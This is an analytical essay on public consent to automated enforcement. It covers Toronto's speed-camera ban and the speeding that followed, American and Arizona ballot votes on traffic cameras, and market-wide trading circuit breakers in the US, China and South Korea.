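A March 2025 survey of 1,500 Ontario drivers for the Canadian Automobile Association, a motoring organisation, found that 73% supported the cameras in school zones and near community centres. About two weeks after the ban began, the non-profit Angus Reid Institute polled 853 Ontario adults for *Need for speed?* (2025). It found that 49% thought the ban was the wrong move and 38% thought it was the right one.

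The answers followed party lines. Among people who had voted for Ford's party that year, 60% backed the ban and 28% opposed it, while 67% of Liberal voters and 69% of New Democratic voters thought it was wrong.

The first poll asked drivers about cameras near schools, and the second asked all adults to judge a decision by a politician they had recently voted for or against, so the difference between the results does not show that a quarter of the public changed its mind. Trust in a politician who opposes a machine probably affects whether people accept the machine, much as trust in the organisation running it did in Wenzelburger and colleagues' German survey.

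When another poll, by Abacus Data, asked people to choose, half preferred speed bumps, signs, other traffic calming and more police, and a third preferred cameras. Many Ontarians evidently approved of the cameras but liked something else better, so they were unlikely to defend the program strongly.

A year later, *Most Toronto, GTA residents want more speed cameras* (Burman, 2026) reported that 68% of Torontonians agreed there should be more. The pollster said that almost half the city might also agree with the premier that the cameras were a cash grab. These opinions are compatible, because a resident can suspect that the city likes the revenue and still want cars to slow down outside the school.

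So the ban did not come from majority opposition to the cameras. Ford's voters favoured the ban by two to one, and Ontario never held a referendum on the cameras, as some American cities have. Strength of feeling probably mattered too, since someone who has just received three fines has more reason to call a politician than someone who vaguely approves of the cameras.

### After the cameras went dark

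Toronto's staff measured speeds again at 104 former camera sites, for three days at each. The City of Toronto's *Supplemental Report on the Safety Impacts of the Cancellation* (2026) found that the share of vehicles going at least 11 km/h over the limit rose from 2.0% to 8.1%. The share speeding at all rose from about 20% while the cameras ran to about 44% afterwards. CP24's *Drivers speeding well above posted limit has surged nearly 400 per cent* (2026) reports that operating speeds rose at 101 of the 104 sites.

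The figure in that headline refers to drivers going at least 16 km/h over the limit, whose share rose from 0.6% to 2.9%. Chow later spoke of a "four hundred per cent increase in speeds", but the 85th percentile speed rose by an average of 4.8 km/h. The city had no comparison sites this time. Still, speeding increased at nearly every site soon after the ban took effect everywhere on the same day, so another explanation is unlikely.

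Ottawa's figures cover a longer period but only six sites. Global News reports that 16% of drivers at those sites kept to the limit before the cameras arrived and 87% did after four years. Compliance was 62% one week after the cameras stopped and 41% after twelve weeks.

Toronto's figures can't establish that deaths increased after the cameras were removed, though an increase is plausible because higher speeds make crashes deadlier. The city had 25 fatal collisions between December 2025 and May 2026. In the same months of the four previous years, all with cameras, it had 25, 16, 21 and 17. News coverage tended to compare the new figure with only the three most recent years, leaving out the first, which also had 25. The four earlier periods average just under 20, and chance alone would produce 25 or more about one time in seven. Only two of the 25 recent collisions happened within 100 metres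 of a former camera. City staff rightly said they needed more time to measure any effect.

### The limit or the fine?

If drivers had come to accept the lower limits, they would probably have kept to them for some time after the cameras stopped. Most of the evidence suggests that they had slowed down to avoid the fine.

Toronto ran its speed cameras for months before it began fining drivers. The city put up signs and sent more than 25,000 warning letters, then started issuing tickets in July 2020. On 40 km/h streets, 41% of vehicles were speeding during the warning period and 28% during the ticketing period. On 30 km/h streets, the share fell from 51% to 38%. The pandemic makes the comparison less reliable, but the prospect of a fine seems to have reduced speeding much more than knowing a camera was there.

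Drivers also sped up again after a mobile camera was moved. For the 2023 evaluation, the city measured speeds on 26 streets with a 40 km/h limit four to six weeks after removing the camera. About 48% of vehicles had been speeding before the camera arrived, 29% while it was there and 43% after it left, so most of the effect had gone within six weeks. The evaluation described this as partial persistence, while SickKids, in its summary of the 2025 paper, said speeding returned to its earlier level.

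A quarter of all drivers in Ottawa stopped complying within a week, which suggests they hadn't formed a habit, since a habit should fade slowly. The city had seemed a possible exception because its compliance had climbed year after year. After twelve weeks, 41% of drivers still kept to the limit, well above the original 16%, so some of the improvement may have lasted, unless compliance was still falling.

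This seems to conflict with Tyler's view that deterrence achieves little. One likely reason for the difference is that the chance of getting caught is small for most offences but high in front of a working speed camera. Fifty metres further on it is close to zero, so a threat can work very well at one spot without changing what drivers think about the limit.

In the terms used earlier, many drivers acquiesced in the speed limit while accepting the camera. In the motoring association's survey, 40% admitted to speeding in the past year and 46% said they deliberately avoided routes with cameras, yet 73% supported having them near schools. People can want a rule enforced because they know how drivers, themselves included, behave without enforcement. Road design also matters. Matti Siemiatycki, who directs the University of Toronto's Infrastructure Institute, said many of these roads feel like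 small highways, and a driver may be going at the speed that feels natural there.

### The case against the cameras

Critics had better arguments than the slogan about a cash grab. A driver could speed for three weeks before hearing about it, so the system was poorly designed to change behaviour. It also punished the wrong person whenever the owner wasn't driving. And because the fine added no demerit points, a rich driver could pay it and keep speeding, and a dangerous driver could collect dozens of fines and keep a clean record.

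The city justified the cameras by the danger to children, but they ran day and night. Staff estimated that switching them off at night and at weekends would reduce the fines issued by $24.3 million a year. At about $90 a ticket, the average implied by the staff's figures on repeat offenders, that is some 270,000 tickets a year at times when most schools were shut. Ford also complained about fines for driving two or four km/h over the limit. Once crossing guards' wages depended on the fines, the city had a financial reason to want drivers to keep speeding, even if nobody at city hall acted on it.

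The most serious objection is that a fine is the wrong tool. A road where one camera issues 70,000 tickets looks badly designed. Rebuilding it would slow everyone at all hours without fining anyone, and the effect would not end when a camera was moved. Some of the cameras' strongest defenders agree with much of this. Faraz Gholizadeh, a road-safety campaigner who lives on Parkside Drive, says in CP24's *Why speed bumps won't solve speeding on major Toronto roads* (2026) that road design is still the most effective way to reduce speeding and that cameras are not a permanent solution.

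These arguments show that Toronto ran its cameras badly in some respects, but most of them support changing the program rather than abolishing it. The city had already scheduled shorter hours and a limit on repeat fines. It could also have followed Guelph and Niagara, which state publicly that the revenue goes back into road safety. Linda Rothman, the SickKids study's senior author, recommends this in Parachute's *Q&A with Dr. Linda Rothman on Automated Speed Enforcement (ASE) in Toronto* (2025), though it might not have persuaded Sarkaria, who objected to the city relying on the money at all. The large number of tickets does little to support some drivers' argument that cameras fail, because the cameras monitored over 114 million vehicle passes during the study and the share of speeders fell.

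The province adopted the argument for redesigning roads, which is harder to answer. Speed bumps work without enforcement, and Sarkaria pointed out that nobody can speed over one. But they don't suit the wide main roads where speeds are highest. Chow said fire engines and ambulances could not cross the bumps as fast as they need to. Narrowing a main road takes years and costs far more than a camera, so for some time a sign is the practical alternative to a camera on many of these roads.

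The ban was still in force in late November 2026. In June, Chow had asked for cameras in school zones, and by November she was asking the province to start by allowing them on large main roads. On 28 November, Ottawa's former police chief, Charles Bordeleau, proposed new rules meant to persuade the province to bring the cameras back (Marano, 2026, *Former Ottawa police chief pitching return of speed cameras*).

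## American votes on traffic cameras

Ontario's residents never voted on speed cameras, but Americans have voted on traffic cameras dozens of times and have nearly always opposed them. Ross reported in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* that voters had rejected cameras in 31 of 34 local votes by November 2014. In Houston in 2010, 52.8% voted against keeping the city's red-light cameras, which photograph cars that enter an intersection after the light has turned red. In Cleveland in 2014, about 78% voted against red-light and speed cameras together.

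### Who keeps the count and who calls the vote

Ross took the count from TheNewspaper.com, a website that opposes the cameras. Its *List of Public Votes Against Red Light Cameras and Speed Cameras* (2025) has since grown to 46 votes, and voters rejected the cameras in 42 of them. In the median vote about 62% were against, though nine of the 42 rejections had less than 55% against. The commentary around the list is partisan, but the numbers seem sound. For Houston and two other cities that voted on the same day, they are within a percentage point of the county results in Safety+Health's *Cities vote on red-light camera enforcement*.

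The list is a poor guide to what Americans in general think, because the cities on it are not typical. *Criminal Deterrence when there are Offsetting Risks* (Gallagher and Fisher, 2017) cites a count of more than 438 communities that had used red-light cameras. Only 40 places appear on the list, some of them two or three times, and 14 of the 46 votes took place in Ohio. Opponents forced many of the votes, much as the bail industry forced California's 2020 referendum on risk scores. In Houston, the organizers were citizens who thought the cameras existed mainly to raise money, while the police and most of the city council wanted to keep them. Opponents will tend to force votes where they expect to win.

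Officials have sometimes called the vote themselves and lost. In November 2025 the government of South Euclid, Ohio, asked residents to lift a camera ban they had passed in 2011 with 55% of the vote. This time 58% voted to keep it.

### Arizona's Proposition 319

On 3 November 2026, 61% of Arizona's voters approved Proposition 319, according to ABC15's *Arizona voters will decide the future of photo enforcement cameras* (2026). State legislators had put it on the ballot by votes of 16 to 12 in the Senate and 37 to 18 in the House (Arizona House of Representatives, *SCR1004*).

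The measure's text is in the Arizona Senate's *Senate Concurrent Resolution 1004* (2026). A city or state agency may use cameras to catch speeders and red-light runners only if it has a signed contract to operate them by 31 December 2026. A city that meets the deadline must then ask its voters at the next general election whether to keep the cameras. Arizona PBS's *Proposition 319* gives the date of that vote as November 2027. If voters reject the cameras, the city has 90 days to shut them off. If voters approve them, the city may keep running them but must hold another vote every ten years.

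Mesa has traffic cameras at 17 intersections and in nine school zones, according to *Arizona Voters Approve Prop 319, Forcing Local Ballot Fights Over Traffic Cameras* (The Phoenix Focal, 2026). Phoenix, Tempe, Scottsdale and Paradise Valley also have them, according to *Arizona voters to decide future of traffic enforcement cameras* (KGUN 9, 2026).

A city without a camera contract at the deadline gets no local vote, so its residents can't choose cameras even if nearly all of them want to, unless the state changes the law again. Will Humble, who directs the Arizona Public Health Association, gave Arizona PBS the example of a small town that doesn't need cameras today but has several dangerous intersections in fifteen years. Its council and police might all want a red-light camera and be unable to install one. The measure gives voters a say only where cameras already exist, though supporters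 presented it as returning power to voters.

The ten-year vote is a better idea than the deadline. Most camera programs continue until somebody organizes against them. A scheduled vote lets residents take the power back without having to campaign for a vote first, and it gives the city a reason to run the program in a way residents will tolerate.

### Tucson declines to ask

Tucson voted to remove its traffic cameras in 2015, with 66% against them. On 1 December 2026 the city council considered signing a new contract before the deadline, which would have let residents decide in 2027 whether to bring the cameras back. The council refused, citing low public support, as Cree reported in the *Arizona Daily Star*. Ferguson (2026) reports in *All those meetings, no deals* that Mayor Regina Romero was conflicted but took the November result on Proposition 319 as the voters' answer, since 58% in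 Tucson had backed it.

That may be reading too much into it. The measure's ballot title included voter approval as well as a prohibition, so someone who wanted Tucson to decide for itself had a reason to vote yes. The council then removed the promised local vote. Still, cameras would probably have lost again, and getting out of a contract after a no vote would cost money. Ferguson also points out that the mayor's seat and two council seats will be on the 2027 ballot, so incumbents would have been running alongside a question about cameras. Tucson regularly appears on lists of the country's most dangerous cities for pedestrians.

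### What opponents object to

Arizona publishes arguments from the public for and against each ballot measure. The Arizona Secretary of State's *Proposition 319* (2026) includes three arguments for restricting cameras, all from individuals, and six against, four of them sponsored by organizations such as AAA Arizona, the state's motoring association. Three people can't speak for the whole 61%, but their complaints closely resemble the reasons legislators wrote into the measure.

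All three supporters said cameras served something other than safety, and two said it was money. One, Emerson Jones of Phoenix, accused the government of treating drivers "like ATM machines". The measure includes a declaration that law enforcement should not exist to generate revenue. AAA Arizona opposed the measure but partly agreed, saying that cities should never use cameras to fill budget gaps and that it campaigns for programs to be revenue-neutral.

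Opponents also complained about the role of private companies in camera enforcement. Mark Lewis of Scottsdale singled out Verra Mobility, which he described as the largest provider of camera enforcement in North America. Legislators listed protection from for-profit law enforcement among the measure's aims.

Kristin Baumgartner of Prescott wrote that safety comes from trained officers who exercise judgment. Michael Grandy, a traffic engineer, replied that a trained officer does review the photographs before a citation goes out. But that review leaves less room for judgment than a traffic stop. An officer looking at photographs can reject a blurred license plate but can't ask the driver what happened or decide that a warning is enough.

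Baumgartner also objected to surveillance, saying that the cameras record people's movements without a warrant. But the measure covers only cameras that issue tickets. It doesn't apply to automatic license-plate readers, as The State Press' *Proposition 319* (2026) notes in its headline. The complaint fits the readers much better, because police use them to log cars whose drivers have done nothing wrong.

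None of the three claimed that cameras ticket innocent drivers by mistake. Lewis came closest, saying that camera systems deny people due process, but that objection concerns how a driver can answer the accusation. So a more accurate camera would not have addressed any of the published objections.

### Fines and contracts

Houston issued about 800,000 red-light tickets at $75 each between 2006 and 2010, and collected about $44 million. Cleveland's cameras brought in nearly $6 million a year, which Ross puts at about 1% of the city's budget. Officials would notice losing that much revenue, though it is too little to fix a city's finances.

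Some supporters of traffic cameras share the suspicion. In October 2020 Chicago's mayor, Lori Lightfoot, proposed ticketing drivers at lower speeds, with a $35 fine for going 6 miles per hour over the limit. Lightfoot called it a safety measure, and traffic deaths had risen sharply that year. But the council passed it as part of the city budget, and ProPublica reports that even the Active Transportation Alliance, a safety group that supports cameras, suspected that the aim was revenue. Chicago had been using cameras since 2003, and by early 2022 they had brought in more than $1.3 billion.

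A camera contractor that gets a share of each ticket earns more when more people break the law, and a long contract can outlast the public's consent. Houston switched off its cameras immediately after the 2010 vote, but its contract ran until 2014. In July 2011 a judge ruled that the city had breached the contract, and the cameras came back on. The council repealed the underlying law a month later, and the parties settled the last lawsuits by January 2012. Kelcie Ralph, a planning researcher at Rutgers, said in the university's *Support for Traffic Cameras Increases* that officials in places such as Anchorage and Chicago had botched the introduction of cameras with fraud, bribery and kickbacks.

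Britain tried changing who kept the money from fines. From 2000 to 2007, local partnerships of police, councils and courts could use fines to recover what they spent on cameras, and the rest went to the national Treasury. National rules generally required them to put cameras where serious crashes had happened and to make them easy to see. Nobody locally could make a profit, but partnerships still needed fines to pay for any expansion, and newspapers kept calling the cameras cash cows. In 2007 the government replaced the arrangement with a road-safety grant that didn't depend on fines. A year later Swindon's council decided to stop paying for its fixed cameras, complaining that it paid for them while the Treasury took the fines.

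Removing the profit therefore removes a bad reason for a city to run cameras, but it may leave the city with too little reason to run them. It also doesn't persuade everyone, since a driver who pays a fine can't easily tell where the money goes. Spending the fines on road safety, as Toronto did and Ralph recommends, keeps the local benefit, but the city still depends on revenue from people breaking the law.

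### What Houston lost by removing its cameras

Supporters of cameras in Arizona relied heavily on crash figures. Humble's ballot argument included a Phoenix police finding that cameras had cut crashes caused by red-light running by 31%. Figures like this leave out every other kind of crash. They can also overstate the cameras' effect, because cities, including Toronto, tend to pick sites with unusually bad recent figures, which often improve even without cameras. San Antonio never had cameras, yet crashes at the 66 intersections that were most dangerous in 2003 had fallen by about half by 2010.

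Gallagher and Fisher avoided this problem by studying the removal of cameras instead of their installation. Houston's vote ended enforcement at all 66 camera intersections at once, regardless of each one's crash record. They used police records from 2003 to 2014 to compare the change in crashes at those intersections with the change at Houston intersections that had never had a camera. They chose comparison intersections with similar crash histories and traffic, and excluded any within half a mile of a camera, where drivers might have changed their habits too.

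After the cameras were turned off, angle crashes, in which a car typically hits another that is crossing its path, rose by 26%. All other crashes, including rear-end ones, fell by 18%. Because angle crashes made up only about a third of the total, the two changes roughly cancelled out, and total crashes fell by a statistically insignificant 3%. Crashes with injuries did not change significantly either. The results were similar when the economists used Dallas, which had kept its cameras, as the comparison.

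The economists' explanation is that a camera makes a fine almost certain for anyone who runs the light, so some drivers brake hard on yellow when it would be safer to keep going, and the car behind hits them. The threat of a fine was much weaker without the cameras. In the first year after the program ended, Houston issued 17,282 red-light tickets citywide, barely more than a single camera intersection had produced in the program's last full year.

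The cameras may still have improved safety. Angle crashes at intersections are about twice as likely as other crashes there to cause an incapacitating injury, so replacing them with rear-end crashes could be worthwhile even if the total number of crashes stays the same. Gallagher and Fisher tried to account for severity and still estimated that the program left the city worse off, but serious injuries are rare and the estimate is uncertain. Houston was also unusual because 82% of its camera intersections were on roads running beside highways. According to Morel (2020), in *You don’t have to put on the red-light cameras*, Gallagher thinks cameras could still work at intersections that have many angle crashes year after year, though redesigning the intersection would generally be better.

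The study makes it harder to dismiss Houston's voters as putting money ahead of safety. They appear to have given up little or no safety, though they couldn't have known that, since the best evidence came from the vote itself. The study also weakens the case that the cameras had justified authority in Raz's sense, since drivers may have done no better with them. These points don't apply directly to speed cameras, which don't force a last-second choice between stopping and going.

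### A camera or a police officer

Some people prefer the camera because no officer is present. In 2019 the political scientists Susan Miller and Lael Keiser showed 394 Americans an invented news story about a local government deciding whether to post police or install a red-light camera at a troublesome intersection. Participants saw the same story with a photograph of either two white or two Black officers.

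Université Laval's *Bureaucratie représentative et attitudes envers la prise de décision automatisée* summarizes an experiment in which 59% of Black respondents preferred the camera when shown a photograph of white officers, compared with 43% when shown Black officers. On a measure that included fairness, the camera scored higher for 69% of those shown white officers and 45% of those shown Black officers. The photograph made no significant difference to white respondents. Black respondents shown white officers were also more likely to put the chance of being searched among the two things that mattered most to fairness (36% versus 16%).

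The camera was identical in both versions, so the change in its rating came from the alternative. The experiment had only 116 Black respondents, all recruited online, which leaves the size of the effect uncertain. But the result suggests a problem with any survey in which people are asked whether they trust a machine without being told what would replace it.

Ralph, Barajas and colleagues (2022), in *Can a racial justice frame help overcome opposition to automated traffic enforcement?*, tested whether racial justice could work as a campaign message for traffic cameras. Some American respondents read a short description of how a camera program would operate. Others read that its purpose was to reduce racial bias and contact with the police. Support was 57% in the first group and 71% in the second. The odds of support (supporters divided by everyone else) were 1.88 times as high with the message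 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.18), so the true effect could be modest or very large. The message had no effect on some groups, but it didn't turn any of them against cameras. The second description was also longer, so some of the effect might come from giving people any reason at all.

The message has some basis in fact. A study of Chicago used cellphone location data to estimate the racial makeup of drivers on particular roads. Where half the drivers were Black, Black drivers accounted for 70% of police stops on average, but their share of camera tickets was only slightly above their share of the traffic, according to UIC Today's *Black drivers stopped by police more than ticketed by speed cameras*. Where half the drivers were white, white drivers received just under half of the camera tickets and fewer than 20% of the police stops, according to Chicago Tribune's *Black Chicago drivers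 more likely to be stopped by police* (2024).

Yet ProPublica found that from 2015 to 2019, households in Chicago's majority-Black ZIP codes received about four camera tickets each, more than twice as many as households in majority-white ones. The two findings are compatible because they use different denominators. A camera may ticket nearly the same share of each group of drivers who pass it, while drivers from some neighborhoods spend much more time on the roads where cameras catch people.

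The city had spread its cameras roughly evenly among Black, Latino and white neighborhoods, but the roads differed. A camera on West 127th Street, in a majority-Black area, stood on a road with four wide lanes next to a steel plant, and in 2020 it issued 22,389 tickets for going at least 11 miles per hour over the limit. One on West Montrose Avenue, in a whiter and richer area, stood on a two-lane street with a pedestrian island and bright crosswalks, and it issued five such tickets. The speed limit was 30 miles per hour on both streets.

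Late fees widened the gap. A $100 ticket could grow to $244, and almost half of low-income residents' tickets incurred extra penalties, compared with 17% for upper-income residents. Officials in Rochester, New York, ended their red-light program in 2016 partly because poorer drivers received the most tickets. In Chicago, however, Black residents also die in traffic crashes at twice the rate of white residents, and researchers there found that speed cameras cut fatal and severe crashes by 15%. Switching off the cameras would spare these neighborhoods the fines, but more of their residents would probably die in crashes. Rebuilding the roads would avoid both the fines and the deaths, as the mayor's policy chief acknowledged.

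### Why cameras do better in polls than in votes

In Ralph and colleagues' experiment, 57% of people supported a camera program after reading only a plain description of it. In the median vote on TheNewspaper.com's list, about 38% of voters supported cameras. Several things could explain the gap, and the voting record allows rough tests of some of them.

Question wording probably matters. The racial-justice message alone moved support by 14 percentage points, and ballot questions also vary. Houston asked whether the city should continue to use cameras to enforce laws relating to traffic safety, and the cameras lost by less than six points. On the same day, Anaheim, California, asked voters to approve a prohibition and Mukilteo, Washington, asked them to approve a repeal, and the cameras lost by 40 points or more in both. The cities differ in many other ways, though, and the cameras lost even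 with Houston's favorable wording. The Arizona Secretary of State's (2026) ballot language mentions neither safety nor money.

Low turnout looks like a weaker explanation. If angry drivers won because few other people voted, the cameras should do better when more people turn out. Nineteen of the 46 votes took place at November elections in even years, when Americans also elect Congress and turnout is usually much higher. The average vote against the cameras was 63% both in those 19 and in the other 27. Arizona's result, also from a November election in an even year, was 61%.

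People don't need a recent fine to vote against traffic cameras, although one may well bring them to the polls. South Euclid had banned cameras for 14 years before its second vote, and opposition was slightly higher than in the first. Some residents may have received tickets in other towns.

Only about 40 places have voted, and opponents choose where to hold the votes, so their choices must explain much of the overall result. Elsewhere, elected officials keep adopting cameras. Rose (2026), in *As speed cameras spread to more states, so does the backlash*, reports that millions of American drivers are encountering speed cameras for the first time or soon will. But opponents' choice of cities can't explain the result in Arizona, where the whole state voted, including people who have never lived near a camera.

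The rest of the gap probably arises because poll respondents and voters are judging different things. A poll respondent can picture a well-run camera outside a school, but a voter has to judge a program run by a particular city, with its own contractor and budget problems. That voter may distrust the whole arrangement while still wanting drivers to stop at red lights. The German survey by Wenzelburger and colleagues is consistent with this explanation.

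Arizona's local votes in 2027 should help show how much the results of camera votes depend on who chooses where they are held. Every city that keeps its cameras past the deadline must hold a vote, whether or not its residents have complained. The test will be imperfect, because councils that expect to lose can decline to sign a contract, as Tucson did. But if cities such as Mesa vote to keep their cameras, the long run of defeats will look more like a result of where opponents chose to seek votes.

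## Automatic trading halts in the United States, China and South Korea

A trading halt affects far more people at once than a traffic camera, and more money is at stake, but nobody pays a fine and the halt usually ends within minutes. A *circuit breaker* is a rule that stops trading automatically when prices fall or rise by a set percentage. American exchanges have used circuit breakers since 1988. China's regulator dropped its circuit breaker in January 2016 after four days. In South Korea, falling prices triggered the main market's circuit breaker 11 times between January and early November 2026.

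### The American rule

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, lost almost 23% of its value. A year later the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, approved the first circuit breakers as a trial. The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022) describes how they have changed since.

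At first, trading stopped for an hour if the Dow fell 250 points in a day, and for two hours if it fell 400. In 1988 those were falls of 12% and 19%. The triggers stayed the same as share prices rose, so the circuit breaker became much more sensitive. By July 1996, a 250-point fall was only 4.5%.

In early 1997 the exchanges raised the triggers to falls of 350 and 550 points in the Dow. That October the Dow fell 350 points, trading stopped for half an hour, and prices then dropped to the second trigger. The total fall was about 7%, which the industry concluded was too small to justify stopping the market. From 1998 the triggers were percentages, starting at 10%. That was too high to halt trading during the "Flash Crash" of May 2010, when prices plunged 9% and rebounded.

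The current triggers date from 2012 and are based on the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large companies. Trading in all US shares stops for 15 minutes if the index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and for another 15 minutes if the fall reaches 13%. At 20%, the market closes for the day. Each 15-minute halt can happen only once a day, and neither applies from 3:25 p.m. onward, so that the market can close in an orderly way at 4 p.m. The 20% closure applies at any time of day.

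Individual stocks have separate trading halts. After the Flash Crash, the SEC approved pauses for selected stocks whose price moved 10% or more within five minutes, according to WatersTechnology's *SEC Approves Circuit Breaker Revamp*. Limit Up-Limit Down later replaced those pauses. It prevents trades outside a band around each stock's average price over the last few minutes. If the price gets stuck at the edge of the band, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes while the rest of the market stays open. The bands limit both rises and falls, while the market-wide rule applies only to falls.

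### Who wrote it

The exchanges write the circuit-breaker rules and the SEC approves them. In July 2021 the New York Stock Exchange proposed making the 2012 version permanent. The other stock exchanges and the brokers' self-regulatory body were expected to file essentially the same text, according to the proposal as published by the SEC. The rules need to be the same everywhere because anxious sellers would go to any exchange that stayed open.

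The proposal was based on a study by a working group of exchange representatives and industry advisers. The SEC initially withheld approval, objecting that the exchange had planned no ongoing check on whether the design still suited the market. The exchange then agreed that a report would follow within six months of any halt, and that the working group would review the rule whenever the market fell by more than 5%. The SEC invited public comments, received none, and approved the amended proposal in March 2022.

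Trading firms knew about the rule and could easily have written to the SEC, and the industry had advisers in the working group. The firms' silence is decent evidence that they accept the rule. It is much weaker evidence about people with retirement savings in the market, most of whom have probably never heard of the rule. But few of these savers need to sell shares within a particular 15 minutes, so the halts mostly inconvenience the professionals who had a say.

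Like Arizona's votes on traffic cameras every ten years, the required reviews happen without anyone having to campaign for them. Specialists consider the question instead of voters, which seems reasonable for choosing between 7% and 10% because that choice depends mainly on how markets behave. The reviews also guard against a repeat of the 1990s, when rising prices changed the rule's effect before anyone revised it.

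### The four halts of March 2020

The 2012 triggers were first used during the pandemic, when the S&P 500 reached the 7% trigger on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020. On the 16th it did so one second after the market opened. Each halt was automatic, but staff from the exchanges, regulators and clearing houses had already joined a conference call to coordinate it, and they stayed on the call until trading resumed.

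The halt mechanism worked well. Trading stopped in more than 9,000 securities, and every stock in the index was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. Some options markets responded slowly, and about 5,000 options trades went through after the halts had begun, but all of these were later cancelled.

The SEC concluded that the evidence of a calming effect was inconclusive, though the halts did not appear to have done any harm. The working group found that quoted prices were less volatile after the halts, and the New York Stock Exchange took this as a sign that the halts had worked. But three of them came at or near the opening, leaving little or no earlier trading for comparison. Prices also tend to be most volatile just after the opening and to settle as the day goes on, so they might have become calmer without a halt. For some stocks, volatility rose afterwards.

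The halts also did not stop the decline. On each of the four days the index fell further after trading resumed, reaching lows 8% to 12.2% below the previous close. But a circuit breaker is supposed to give people time to think, and they may well decide in that time that shares are worth less.

The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' own trade association, was more positive. Its announcement, *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*, describes a study of detailed trading records from the same four halts. On average, selling pressure eased after trading resumed, returns stabilized and prices became more informative. But firms that stand ready to buy and sell became more reluctant to do so after a market-wide halt than after a pause in a single stock.

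The federation compared trading before and after each halt, a method that has the problem the SEC had raised. Markets often calm down after a violent fall anyway, and nobody can observe what would have happened that same morning without the halt. The federation also represents the businesses that operate the halts, so it has an interest in finding that they work. Its results may still be right, but that interest is a reason to give weight to the SEC's more cautious reading of the same events.

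### Can a halt bring itself on?

The best-known objection to circuit breakers is the *magnet effect*, in which being close to the threshold for a halt makes prices move toward it faster. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) derive such an effect from a mathematical model of a market and report that trading data support the model's predictions.

The effect can occur without panic. Investors who are more optimistic about shares than others borrow money to buy more of them. They can manage the risk by selling some shares whenever prices fall, but not while the market is closed. If bad news arrives during a closure, they could lose more than they own. So when a closure looks likely, they sell shares to pay down their debts before it happens.

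Some investors have to sell to more pessimistic ones, who will pay less, so the price near the threshold is lower than it would be without a circuit breaker. Other investors can anticipate this and lower their bids. Each piece of bad news then moves the price further than it otherwise would, which makes the price more likely to hit the threshold. In the model, volatility rises sharply and trading surges as the price approaches the threshold.

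This doesn't necessarily make circuit breakers harmful overall. Chen and colleagues find that investors can end up better or worse off, depending on why they trade. A halt hurts investors who trade to share risks, such as a pension fund that needs to reduce its exposure. It can help those who trade on mistaken beliefs by preventing those trades.

The federation's study found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts in March 2020. The working group also found no magnet effect, reasoning that the index settled at levels unrelated to the 7% and 13% triggers. This argument is weak because the magnet effect concerns how fast prices approach a threshold, not where they end up. The index also came within one percentage point of the second trigger on 16 March.

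The federation's finding is better evidence, but March 2020 was a poor test. Three of the halts came at or near the opening, one of them after a single second, so investors had little time to rush toward the threshold. The 18 March halt came in the middle of the day, but it is only one case. The model can compare the same market with and without a circuit breaker, which no study of real trading can do, but its results depend on assumptions about who borrows and why. The academics who built it don't operate an exchange, though they too can benefit from a striking result.

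Both sides could be right about different rules. A borrower has little reason to sell before a 15-minute pause, because not much can go wrong in 15 minutes, but a much better reason to sell before a closure that lasts until the next morning.

### China's four days

China's first market-wide circuit breaker took effect at the start of 2016. If the CSI 300, an index of large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen, rose or fell by 5%, trading stopped for 15 minutes. At 7%, the market closed for the day.

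China's stock market closed early on 4 January 2016, the first day of trading under the rule, and again on 7 January. *Chinese stock markets nosedive* (2016), from the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies (BOFIT), reports that the second closure came half an hour into the morning. The first halt had taken up 15 minutes of that time, so investors could trade for only about 15 minutes that day. That evening the China Securities Regulatory Commission suspended the rule, saying it had increased volatility instead of reducing it.

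The two triggers were much too close together. Suppose the index had closed at 6,000 the day before. Trading would stop at 5,700 and resume 15 minutes later. A further fall of 120 points, or 2.1%, would then close the market until the next day. Anyone thinking of selling that afternoon had to sell at once or risk being unable to sell that day. Each sale pushed the index closer to the second trigger, which gave the next person more reason to hurry.

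Under the American rule, the first halt comes at 5,580, the level at which the Chinese market would close. The second trigger is 360 points lower and causes only another 15-minute halt. The index would have to fall 780 points after the first halt, or 14% from that level, before the market closed for the day. The American rule's second trigger is six percentage points below its first, and closure is 13 percentage points below it. The Chinese rule closes the market at its second trigger, only two percentage points below the first.

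China also set its first trigger low for such a volatile market. BOFIT notes that it would have stopped trading 20 times in the summer of 2015. By contrast, the American working group counted only 16 times since 1962 that the S&P 500 had fallen 7% during a trading day.

The circuit breaker may not have caused all of the selling. Investors had other reasons to sell, because a six-month ban on share sales by major shareholders was about to expire and a survey of manufacturers had been disappointing. The regulator partly extended the ban the same day it suspended the circuit breaker, so calmer trading afterwards wouldn't show which change had helped. The regulator's judgment against the circuit breaker is some evidence, because it was admitting that its own new policy had failed. But blaming a badly designed rule was also more convenient than blaming the economy or the government's handling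 of the previous summer's crash.

Two closures are too few to tell how much of the selling the rule caused, but the incentive to rush to sell is clear from the numbers. Keeping the rule would have been risky. In 2016 a subcommittee advising the SEC suggested raising the first American trigger from 7% to 10%, citing evidence that selling pressure in China had increased as the market approached its 7% limit. The SEC later considered the suggestion and kept 7%.

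The suspension also shows how quickly an authority can take power back from a machine when nothing prevents it. The Chinese regulator suspended the automatic halts in an evening, while Houston needed a council vote and a legal settlement to get rid of its red-light cameras for good.

### South Korea in 2026

South Korea's triggers are much further apart than China's were. If the KOSPI, the country's main share index, stays at least 8% below the previous close for a minute, trading stops for 20 minutes. A second stage applies at 15%, and at 20% the market closes for the day, according to 뉴스토마토's *코스피 8% 급락에 서킷브레이커 발동…올해 들어 8번째* (2026). After a first halt at 8%, the index would have to fall another 13% from that level to close the market.

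Press reports disagree on how many times circuit breakers halted the KOSPI in 2026. A report by the Yonhap news agency in The Korea Times, *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026), covered the seventh halt, on 13 July. The eighth came on 28 July. The market halted again the next day, but a Yonhap report in The Korea Times, under the same headline, also called that halt the eighth. This probably explains why Yonhap counted the halt of 6 November as the tenth, in The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026), while 윤 (2026), in *미국발 'AI 쇼크' 韓 증시 초토화⋯'검은 금요일' 코스피 5000선 붕괴*, counted it as the eleventh, which fits the dates better.

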